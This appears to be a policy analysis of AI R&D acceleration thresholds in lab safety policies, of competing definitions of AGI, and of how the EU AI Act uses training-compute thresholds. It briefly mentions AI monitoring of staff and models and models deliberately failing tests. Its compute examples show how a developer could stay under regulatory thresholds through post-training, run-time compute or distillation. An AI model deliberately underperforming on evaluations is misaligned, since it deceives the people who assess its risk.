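Whether Anthropic had already met its threshold probably depended on which of the two readings applied. The company reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that, if the code was as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output under every economic model he tried. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion, and the increase may well include a lot of unnecessary code.

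In April Anthropic also added a substitution test. The threshold is now met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, which is much harder than replacing one entry-level researcher. The other way to meet the threshold is a doubled pace, which is enough even if people still do some of the work. This partly answers METR's criticism.

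A doubling in the pace of AI progress counts toward the threshold only if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. When Anthropic's Mythos models improved unusually fast, the company attributed the gains it could identify to human research, so that jump would not have counted, however large it was.

### When AI only keeps progress steady

The April wording compared the actual pace of progress with the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Progress could therefore count as doubled even if it was no faster than the year before. For example, suppose AI capabilities have been improving at a pace of 1, and a chip shortage would cut that to 0.5, but AI tools double it back to 1.

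Anthropic decided in July that this shouldn't meet the threshold. The pace must now also be double the fastest pace Anthropic has observed over at least three generations of models without significant AI contributions. In the example, the actual pace is 1 and the required pace is 2. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI faster and faster. If a slowdown from other causes keeps cancelling out the help from AI, progress may stay level.

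It also tightened a related condition. The April version required only that continuing the trend "could" lead to even greater acceleration, but since July this has had to seem likely.

This reasoning is sound but doesn't address what happens when the chip shortage ends. The pace would return to 1 without AI and would be 2 with it, so Anthropic would suddenly meet the threshold even though its AI had not improved. Its research would also have depended heavily on AI before then. Anthropic has a separate threshold for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, which could cover some of the danger from this dependence. The definition also lets Anthropic act on a doubling it expects, so it could act early if it foresaw the end of the shortage.

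The new comparison can also raise the threshold if people speed up research by themselves. Suppose the average pace from 2018 to 2024 was 1, and human ingenuity then raised it to 1.5 for three generations of models. A pace of 2 would have met the threshold under the February wording, but the July wording requires a pace of 3.

### The August report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the new definition first among the policy changes since the previous report. Anthropic judged that the threshold had not been met, but SiliconANGLE quotes the company as "less confident in this assessment" than before. Anthropic thought that most of the acceleration in 2025 had causes other than AI, but that AI had since become a key reason the faster trends continued.

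In the public version, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. It was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also thought the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

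The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

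### How fast is Anthropic improving its AI?

A team from METR then spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It examined internal performance data, staffing, computing power and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the team found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025.

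However, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. "Aggregate capabilities" has no natural unit, so the verdict depends on how assessors weight the tests, as with any ability made up of several skills. Anthropic avoided the word "intelligence", but its threshold still requires a measure of overall ability. METR's evidence also came mostly from tasks with clear answers, so it may be a poor guide to performance on messier research.

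Whether the pace of progress has doubled could also depend on whose models are counted. When METR included models from other companies, its estimate of the acceleration fell to 1.4. The 2025 version of the threshold explicitly referred to the most capable model in the world, whichever company had made it. The current version refers to "AI aggregate capabilities" without specifying whose.

Outsiders can't check much of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster, which is a real danger if the concern is that AI progress is already too fast.

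Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared METR's findings with the July wording and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but hadn't taken part in the study or seen the redacted evidence.

### Met by expectation

Four days after Cotra's post, Anthropic agreed that it had met the threshold, but for a different reason. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the company's stock market filing. On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened and added that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models "rather than on what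 we have observed from current models".

One day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it didn't think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. Including expected doublings helps because by the time benchmark scores show that progress has doubled, the research behind those scores is already months old.

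Anthropic's forecasts for future models are also harder to check. The company didn't disclose which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR had to leave the forecasts out of its public assessment.

Once it meets the threshold, Anthropic plans to record all critical activity in AI development and have AI search the records for threats, including suspicious behaviour by its own staff and models. The plan also includes ambitious security research, systematic tests of the models' alignment, and reports that outsiders review, but it doesn't require a pause.

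Anthropic has promised to delay development in some circumstances, for instance if it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The policy defines a highly capable model as one that crosses this threshold. But a doubled pace describes a company's research, not a single model, and Anthropic has met the threshold without naming a model that crosses it. The definition therefore leaves unclear when, if ever, meeting the threshold makes a particular model highly capable. That will need to be settled, though it may not matter much for the delay, since Anthropic has close competitors.

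### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's definitions

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have thresholds for automated AI research, but a company could meet one of the three definitions and still be far from meeting another.

| Threshold | Replacing or helping people | Speeding up progress | Baseline for speed or help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Replaces all its research scientists and engineers | Twice as fast | Both the expected pace without AI and the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much |
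| OpenAI High, 2025 | Helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | – | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI Critical, 2025 | A superhuman research-scientist agent | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time, sustained for several months | Progress in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Automates the work of any Google team that is improving AI, at similar cost | Substantially faster | Historical rates |

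OpenAI's High threshold depends on how much AI helps researchers, which is close to the productivity reading that Anthropic rejected in April. A company whose researchers all had excellent AI assistants could reach that threshold long before progress doubled.

OpenAI's Critical threshold requires progress to be five times as fast as normal. In Anthropic's example, where a normal year brings 9×, a full year at that pace would bring 9⁵, or about 59,000×, compared with the 81× that Anthropic requires. If METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace is about right, Anthropic would still be far below OpenAI's speed threshold. But reaching OpenAI's threshold can also halt development, so OpenAI had more reason to set it high.

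Google DeepMind gives no number for speed, so "substantially" could mean 1.3 times as fast or five times. "Any team" could also mean either at least one team, perhaps a small one with routine work, or every team, which would be close to Anthropic's test for its whole research staff.

### Clarification or a moving line?

Anthropic may have been honestly trying to clarify what it always meant, or it may have moved the threshold as its models approached it. The direction of the changes fits the second explanation. In 2024, Anthropic stopped treating replication as a trigger for safeguards. It later removed the entry-level researcher standard, two weeks after saying that level was increasingly hard to rule out. The April revision excluded the productivity reading, which Anthropic may well have satisfied by then, and the July revision added a comparison and made a condition stricter. Only the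 new substitution test clearly made the threshold easier to meet, and that test was unlikely to be met first.

Anthropic also described the April change in two slightly different ways. On its website, it wrote that the update didn't significantly change the policy's substance, but in its change log it mentioned "some substantive changes" to the definition that made it better reflect the original intent.

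Still, people also raise a threshold when they learn that they set it too low. Anthropic published each version with dated reasons that are specific enough to assess, and in July it said openly that the threshold was difficult to put into practice. The steady-progress case is a real problem with the April wording, and the July revision solves it. The productivity reading was always poorly suited to a threshold about runaway progress, since researchers can become more productive without their company's models improving any faster.

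The November determination is the best evidence against the idea that Anthropic was avoiding its own threshold. The company could have said that none of its models had crossed the threshold, but it used the wording about expectations to reach the opposite conclusion. It wasn't entirely free to stay silent, though, because METR had just published its findings and a company that sells shares can get into legal trouble for misleading investors.

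Anthropic had also loosened the requirements that applied once a model crossed the threshold. Under the 2025 policy, AI R&D-5 required, at a minimum, security strong enough to stop governments from stealing the model. Since February 2026, that standard has appeared only among Anthropic's non-binding recommendations for the whole industry. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Someone who compared only the definitions would miss this change, which probably matters more than any of the new wording in April or July.

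The changes to the definition look more like clarification than evasion, but Anthropic benefits from a higher threshold, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each change mattered. Anthropic could make this easier by publishing its determinations under both the old and new wording for a year after each revision. The public would then have known if Opus 4.6's successors had reached the level of an entry-level researcher in the summer of 2026, even though that level no longer triggered anything.

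## Rival definitions of artificial general intelligence

Companies have kept the term "AGI" out of their safety thresholds, but OpenAI and Microsoft put it in a contract. From 2019 to 2026, AGI's arrival would have changed what Microsoft could use and what OpenAI had to pay, so the two companies needed a way to tell whether it had arrived.

The physicist Mark Gubrud was among the first to use the term "artificial general intelligence". *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Gubrud applied it in 1997 to AI that rivals the human brain in complexity and speed and can do essentially any industrial or military job that needs human intelligence. In the early 2000s the researchers Shane Legg, Ben Goertzel and Peter Voss popularised it for a system that could learn to do any cognitive task a competent person can. Later definitions differ in both what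 they measure and how high they set the threshold.

### Paid work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition tests whether AI could substitute for human workers, which people care about because many of their hopes and fears about AI concern jobs.

The charter doesn't explain how to count "most". Suppose an economy has ten equally common jobs, and the six worst-paid account for 30% of all wages. An AI system that outperforms people only in those six outperforms them in most jobs, but not in most of the work by value. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, settles this by weighting jobs by money. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes his "Economic Turing Test", which an AI agent passes if an employer hires it for a job without knowing that it is AI. Mann would say that "transformative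 AI", the term he prefers to AGI, has arrived when agents can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted this way.

Falling prices also make it harder to judge whether AI does most of the valuable work. If people earn $100 for all the work in an economy, and AI takes over $60 worth of it for $5, the total cost of work falls to $45 and AI's share is only 11%. At the new prices, AI doesn't do most of the valuable work, even though it still does everything that people used to earn $60 for. Assessors can avoid this problem by fixing the list of jobs and wages at a particular date. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* raises another question they have to settle, which is whether to count work that AI could do but that employers or the law won't let it do.

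Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the charter favours economic productivity over care, ethical judgement and other things people value. Rule-makers have a further reason to avoid its definition, because a model could be better than any human at breaking into computers and still be poor at most paid work.

### Performance and generality

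Meredith Ringel Morris, Shane Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two scales in *Levels of AGI* (2023). One measures how well a system performs, and the other whether it is narrow or general. A general system can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
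| Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

Morris and colleagues counted a system as reaching a given level of AGI only if it performed at that level on most of the tasks assessed. They thought "Competent AGI" was closest to what people had usually meant by AGI. They put autonomy on a separate scale because people can choose to use a very capable system only as a tool. The paper described what a good set of tests would look like but did not supply one, so assessors would still have to choose the tasks.

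The narrow scale is more useful than the general one for setting a risk threshold. A general model rated Emerging might still perform at the Expert level in designing toxins, and averaging in all its other tasks would obscure this.

Legg has since used "Minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive tasks that people can typically do. He distinguishes it from "full AGI", which could do whatever human minds can, including things only exceptional people manage, such as devising new theories in physics. A system falls short of Minimal AGI if it fails at things we would expect almost anyone to do, so a model that proves theorems but can't reliably count coffee mugs might not qualify.

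### Ten cognitive abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It gives AI systems a score out of 100, with 10 points for each of ten abilities. The abilities come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from decades of test results.

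| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled in about two and a half years, but the score for storing long-term memories stayed at zero, because neither model could keep learning from experience as a new employee does. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a model could score 90 overall and still have a kind of amnesia. Their definition requires a full score for AGI, so the equal weights affect how close a model seems to AGI but not whether it qualifies.

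It is also unclear whether a test designed for people measures the same ability in a machine, as Aguilera Briones points out. Psychologists ask people to repeat long strings of digits because this strains their working memory. A computer can repeat them because it has stored the text.

The list of abilities is better suited to comparing a model with an educated adult than to judging how dangerous the model is. It gives hearing as much weight as reasoning, although a model that can't hear could still write the code for a cyberattack.

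### Reward in every computable environment

In 2007 Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published a definition of intelligence that doesn't mention humans. They started from the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
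- μ (mu) is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. A chess game or a maze could be one.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward is never more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
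- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- Σ (sigma) is the instruction to add up the results.
- Υ (upsilon) is the total, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

If the shortest programs for three environments are 3, 5 and 10 bits long, the environments have weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. An agent that gets the full reward of 1 in the simplest environment and nothing in the other two has a total of 0.125. An agent that gets 0.6 in the simplest and the full reward in the other two has a total of 0.6/8 + 1/32 + 1/1,024, or about 0.107. The first agent therefore counts as more intelligent, even though it fails in two of the three environments.

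The sum in Legg and Hutter's definition covers infinitely many environments, so they needed to weight each one. They gave simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more credence.

Nobody can calculate the result for a real system, since no program can find the shortest program for every environment. The length also depends on the programming language. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that this choice makes an agent's score entirely subjective, because an odd enough language can give almost any agent a very high or very low score. The formula has no cut-off for AGI, only higher and lower scores. Fletcher and Khan consider it powerful for building theories but note that it does not address governance. A laboratory where someone could make a pathogen is an extremely complex environment, so the formula would give it almost no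 weight.

### Learning from little

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, objected in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers can buy skill at a task with enough training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at tasks it wasn't prepared for. The centre of his formula is a ratio:

generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

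Generalisation difficulty measures how much a task differs from the system's training. Priors are the relevant knowledge that designers built into the system, and experience is the relevant information it received while learning. The full formula also includes the skill level the system reaches and the value of each task, then averages over different courses of training and a stated range of tasks.

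Suppose, with made-up numbers, two systems reach the same skill at a task of difficulty 0.6. Both have priors of 0.1, but the first needed experience of 0.2 and the second 1.1. Dividing difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2 for the first and 0.6 ÷ 1.2 = 0.5 for the second, so the first learned four times as efficiently. Like Legg and Hutter's quantities, Chollet's depend on the lengths of shortest programs, so they can't be calculated exactly. He uses the ARC benchmarks as a practical substitute.

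Learning efficiency matters for a risk threshold mainly because it affects how long a safety determination stays valid. If a model can learn a new skill from a few documents, someone may teach it a dangerous one the week after testers clear it.

### Seven verdicts on GPT-4

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is old by 2026 standards, but an unusual number of people have judged it against different definitions of artificial general intelligence.

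| Who judged it, and how | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Microsoft researchers, from a wide range of trial tasks | "Sparks" of AGI |
| Elon Musk, in a lawsuit against OpenAI | AGI |
| Morris and colleagues, by levels (ChatGPT) | Emerging AGI |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, by ten abilities | 27 out of 100 |
| Chollet's ARC puzzles (the later GPT-4o) | 5% |
| OpenAI, by its charter | No declaration of AGI |
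| Legg and Hutter's formula | Impossible to calculate |

These people mostly agreed about what the model could do. Musk also had a legal reason for his answer, because OpenAI's licence to Microsoft did not cover AGI. OpenAI had a commercial reason to disagree with him in court.

Researchers still disagree about what counts as AGI, even as models improve. Astra's high ARC scores make it much harder to argue on Chollet's grounds that it isn't AGI, but Hendrycks and colleagues would still not call a model AGI if it couldn't store new long-term memories, however well it did at everything else.

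### Scoring the definitions

In a 2026 framework, Aguilera Briones tries to compare definitions by how well they would serve as public standards that independent assessors could use to settle whether a system is AGI. The framework rates each definition on five criteria and includes an unscored audit of who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies it and who can revise it.

| Definition | Can people test it? | Does it require breadth? | Is it explicit about autonomy? | Is the standard of comparison clear? | Do results stay comparable? |
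|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outperforming people at many tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Google DeepMind's levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Ten cognitive abilities | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet's efficiency | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

Aguilera Briones then applied the definitions to the strong claim that generative AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim could hold only under the definition in the first row, and only if assessors accepted the chosen tasks as broad enough. It failed under Chollet's definition and under the ten-abilities definition, which also uses a well-educated adult as its standard but requires AI to match that adult on every ability. The systems were at the Emerging level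 on DeepMind's scale. There wasn't enough evidence about whether AI could replace workers to judge the claim under the charter's definition.

The framework usefully exposes an easily missed switch, in which someone invokes a standard that sounds demanding, "a well-educated adult", but then counts only the tasks that AI does well. But Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, scored them and ran the demonstration alone, and nobody has checked whether other assessors would give the same scores. Aguilera Briones also assembled the performance-based definition, which scored so badly, from common formulations, so its low scores don't count against any particular person's view.

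The evidence comes from sources published in 2024 and 2025, and newer models' ARC scores have mostly removed one reason for rejecting the claim. Scoring well on Aguilera Briones's criteria doesn't make a definition suitable for a risk threshold. Aguilera Briones designed them to settle disputes, and accepts that a definition meant to trigger precautions early should tolerate more false alarms.

### The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

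When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for its research. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects this and later statements. OpenAI's description of its structure, quoted in Fortune (2024), said that "the board determines when we've attained AGI" and that Microsoft's licences excluded such a system. OpenAI's board could therefore cut Microsoft off from future technology by deciding that OpenAI had met a vague condition. According to The Information, Microsoft's executives had few reservations at the time because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

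In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had set a more concrete definition of AGI. The companies would consider AGI achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate about $100 billion, the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. The Decoder described this as an addition to the wording of OpenAI's charter and noted that OpenAI didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029. The companies hadn't published the agreement, so the public account of the profit test comes from The Information's report, which relied on documents OpenAI had given to investors.

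The profit test makes sense as protection for investors, because Microsoft would keep its access until OpenAI could pay what it owed. It is a strange measure of intelligence, because OpenAI could have met it by selling enough advertising around an ordinary chatbot. A model able to shut down power stations might not have met it if it earned too little. The wording also left some doubt about whether OpenAI had to earn the profits or only be capable of earning them.

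The clause may also have discouraged people from measuring progress. According to Goldman, Wired reported a debate inside OpenAI over whether publishing a paper on measuring AI progress could make it harder for the company to declare AGI later. By August 2025 Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion, was reportedly pushing to remove the clause and had considered walking away from the deal.

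OpenAI and Microsoft announced a compromise on 28 October 2025. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). Fewer of Microsoft's rights would depend on that declaration. On 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new investment from other companies, it said in a joint statement with Microsoft that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it "remains the same" (Microsoft published the same text). Two months later, the companies replaced the terms again.

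| Right or payment | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights | Until AGI | Licence no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may sell through any cloud provider |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
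| OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |

The panel improved on the earlier arrangement, in which the party that stood to gain from a declaration of AGI also decided whether it was true. But according to the announcement, the panel would check a declaration by OpenAI, not start its own inquiry. The companies didn't announce the panel's members or publish the definition it would apply, so outsiders couldn't have predicted a verdict or judged whether it was fair.

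Microsoft (2026) announced the April terms without mentioning "AGI". It said that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm, took this to mean that the AGI condition had been removed. OpenAI's Greg Brockman confirmed in September that "AGI" was no longer tied to a contractual trigger.

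Microsoft said the new terms were a way to gain flexibility and certainty. It didn't say that AGI had proved impossible to define, and the companies may just have wanted to settle a commercial argument. Still, they had good lawyers and a lot of money at stake, and in almost seven years they changed the test, then changed who applied it, and finally stopped relying on it, without a declaration of AGI ever triggering the clause.

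### Declaring an AGI era

Once the clause was gone, OpenAI's executives could talk about AGI without affecting what the company owed Microsoft. Brockman did so at Astra's launch, telling reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but leaving users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios. He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When asked whether he was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report by The New Stack, which Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

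Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called the term "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast. He said declaring AGI would have no significance, though he also thought AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close. His position is compatible with Brockman's, since both men thought the term was vague and that current models more or less fitted it. Brockman still used it at a product launch.

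Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, one of OpenAI's major partners, wrote a few days later that "AGI has arrived". Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he fully expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He added that AGI did have meaning for a company that needed to "achieve" it to keep raising money. Johnson made the more basic objection that there was no stable definition or measure to judge the claim against, and that a high benchmark score alone can't show that a system belongs in a new category of intelligence. Siegler thought AGI had become a marketing term and complained that his computer still couldn't get his mother home from the airport.

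Walsh will probably win his bet, but that would refute Brockman only if AGI has to match people at everything. Johnson's objection is harder to answer, but it also applies to the claim that Astra isn't AGI, since nobody can show that without a stable definition either.

### The argument that AGI is already here

Some people who don't sell AI models had reached Brockman's conclusion months earlier. In February 2026 the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence.

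They argued that general intelligence doesn't require perfection or knowledge of every subject, since we credit people with it who have neither. Nor does it require outperforming everyone or resembling a human, since we could recognise intelligence in an alien. It requires only enough breadth and depth, and they thought that models which converse fluently, solve hard mathematical problems and help with research have both. We infer other people's intelligence from similar evidence without examining their brains, so they saw a double standard in demanding more of machines.

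They also replied to the usual objections, including that models need far more data than children do. A slow learner, they argued, can still end up intelligent. Chollet would reject this reply because he measures intelligence by the speed of learning. The double-standard argument also has a weakness. When a person passes a bar exam, we can safely assume they have many other abilities, because people's abilities tend to go together. Models' abilities are more uneven, so asking for more evidence from a machine isn't necessarily prejudice.

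Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains much broader abilities, because predicting text well requires a lot of knowledge about the world. Human abilities are less tied to language, since someone who loses the ability to speak after brain damage may still play chess and compose music.

If Agüera y Arcas is right, AGI arrived with the first large language models. Chen and colleagues would place its arrival no later than early 2026, Brockman around September 2026, and Walsh at some point in the future. Depending on which definition it used, a law that required safeguards at "AGI" could have applied to models that struggled with arithmetic, or might not yet apply even to Astra.

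### Drop the term or keep it?

In the summer of 2025, Altman called AGI "not a super-useful term", and others in the industry called it overhyped. Christopher Symons, the chief AI scientist of a digital health company, told Goldman that people who promote AGI draw resources away from uses that could help society sooner. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, argues that the term creates an illusion of consensus and makes choices about values look like technical facts. It urges researchers to state more specific goals and to accept that different communities will want different ones.

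Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, suspected that Altman was dropping the term to avoid regulation. He told Goldman that Altman was like a cocaine salesman who says it's unclear whether cocaine is really a drug. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said that some companies are explicitly trying to build systems smarter than any human, and that this is dangerous "whatever you call this".

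Tegmark is right that a company can benefit from confusion about what it is building. But companies can also easily avoid a vague term like AGI, and OpenAI's safeguards for Astra didn't depend on it. If rule-makers specify which abilities worry them, an executive gains little by calling AGI meaningless.

The term "artificial general intelligence" has been of some use as a name for a goal. Goertzel remembers that in the 1990s people thought anyone who talked about building thinking machines was "a nutcase", and the label helped those who wanted to build them find one another. The term is also useful as a warning, because the public can learn from it roughly how far the companies intend to go. Neither use requires a precise boundary, just as people can aim to make a country rich without agreeing on the exact point at which it becomes rich.

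A trigger for governments to reassess their plans needs a definition. Sarma and colleagues suggest basing the trigger on signs that are easier to observe than AGI, such as AI systems that independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. They also report that asking experts about the same definition of AGI in different ways can shift their forecasts by 10 to 15 years.

Replacing the term "AGI" doesn't guarantee a clearer one. According to The Decoder, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have said that they want to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and that they will "define what that means" at that point instead of trying to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. Postponing the definition does little harm in a statement of ambitions, but it would be a serious defect in a risk threshold, because OpenAI could choose the definition after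 seeing what its system could do.

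## How laws and bills define the AI they regulate

Legislators can't wait to see what AI can do before defining it, because companies need to know in advance whether a law covers them. They also have to consider how judges will read their definitions. Courts in many jurisdictions give legal terms their widely shared "ordinary meaning", according to *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of 101 definitions of terms for advanced AI. A judge may therefore take "frontier AI" to mean something that no expert means by it. The review also cites research showing that AI researchers mostly define AI by its technical functions, while policymakers more often compare it with people. The main laws on the most capable models start instead with the number of arithmetic operations used to train them.

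### Two levels in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates "general-purpose AI models" at two levels. A model belongs to the lower level if it displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Its provider, usually the company that puts it on the market, must document it and publish a summary of its training data. If the model also has "high-impact capabilities", the provider must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

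The EU set its bar for "generality" so low that nobody needs a theory of intelligence to apply it. The Act's preamble suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count. In 2025 the European Commission, which enforces these rules, issued stricter guidelines, under which a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Because generality is about the range of tasks a model can do, not how dangerous it is, a model that only designs proteins doesn't qualify, even if it could help someone design a toxin.

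High-impact capabilities are harder to identify because their definition depends on other companies' models. They are capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Under a literal reading, a model that could help a novice obtain a pathogen would qualify in the year it led the field. Two years later, after better models had overtaken it, it would no longer qualify, even though it would be just as dangerous.

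The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will.

The provider can contest the presumption in the same notification by arguing that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. A company that used 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model that translates 400 languages, but writes poor code and knows little biology, might have a good case. If the Commission rejects the argument, the stricter duties still apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Its criteria include the model's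 size, training data, autonomy, tools and number of users. A provider can ask for a designation to be reassessed after six months if it has new reasons.

Under the EU's AI Act, the company bears the burden of proof above 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training compute, and the Commission bears it below. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" standard also put the burden on those who wanted to go without safeguards, but it set no numerical threshold. The EU's threshold measures the computation used in training, not the probability of danger.

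### What a compute threshold misses

Training compute is a convenient proxy because a company can estimate it before training starts, two engineers with the same records will get nearly the same answer, and a model can't lower it by failing a test on purpose. However, it has weaknesses that appear in ordinary cases.

A company might train a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Engineers usually estimate six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × 10¹¹ × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's threshold. The company then uses another 5 × 10²³ operations to train the model to find flaws in software, rewarding it for each one it finds. The EU counts this later training too, but the total is 9.5 × 10²⁴, so the presumption doesn't apply, even though the later training may have turned a poor hacker into a good one with about 5% of the computation.

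Computation at run time doesn't count towards the threshold. This model uses about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so an attempted break-in that takes a million tokens uses about 2 × 10¹⁷. If each attempt has a 0.3% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 1,000 attempts have about a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). Together they use about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.002% of what the training took. OpenAI's o3 likewise scored higher on ARC-AGI with more computation at run time and no further training.

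Developers can also stay under a computing threshold through distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. The small model can gain much of the large one's ability with far less computation. New York's legislature tried to close this gap in the AI bill it passed in June 2025, which covered any model distilled from a covered one if its computing cost exceeded $5 million.

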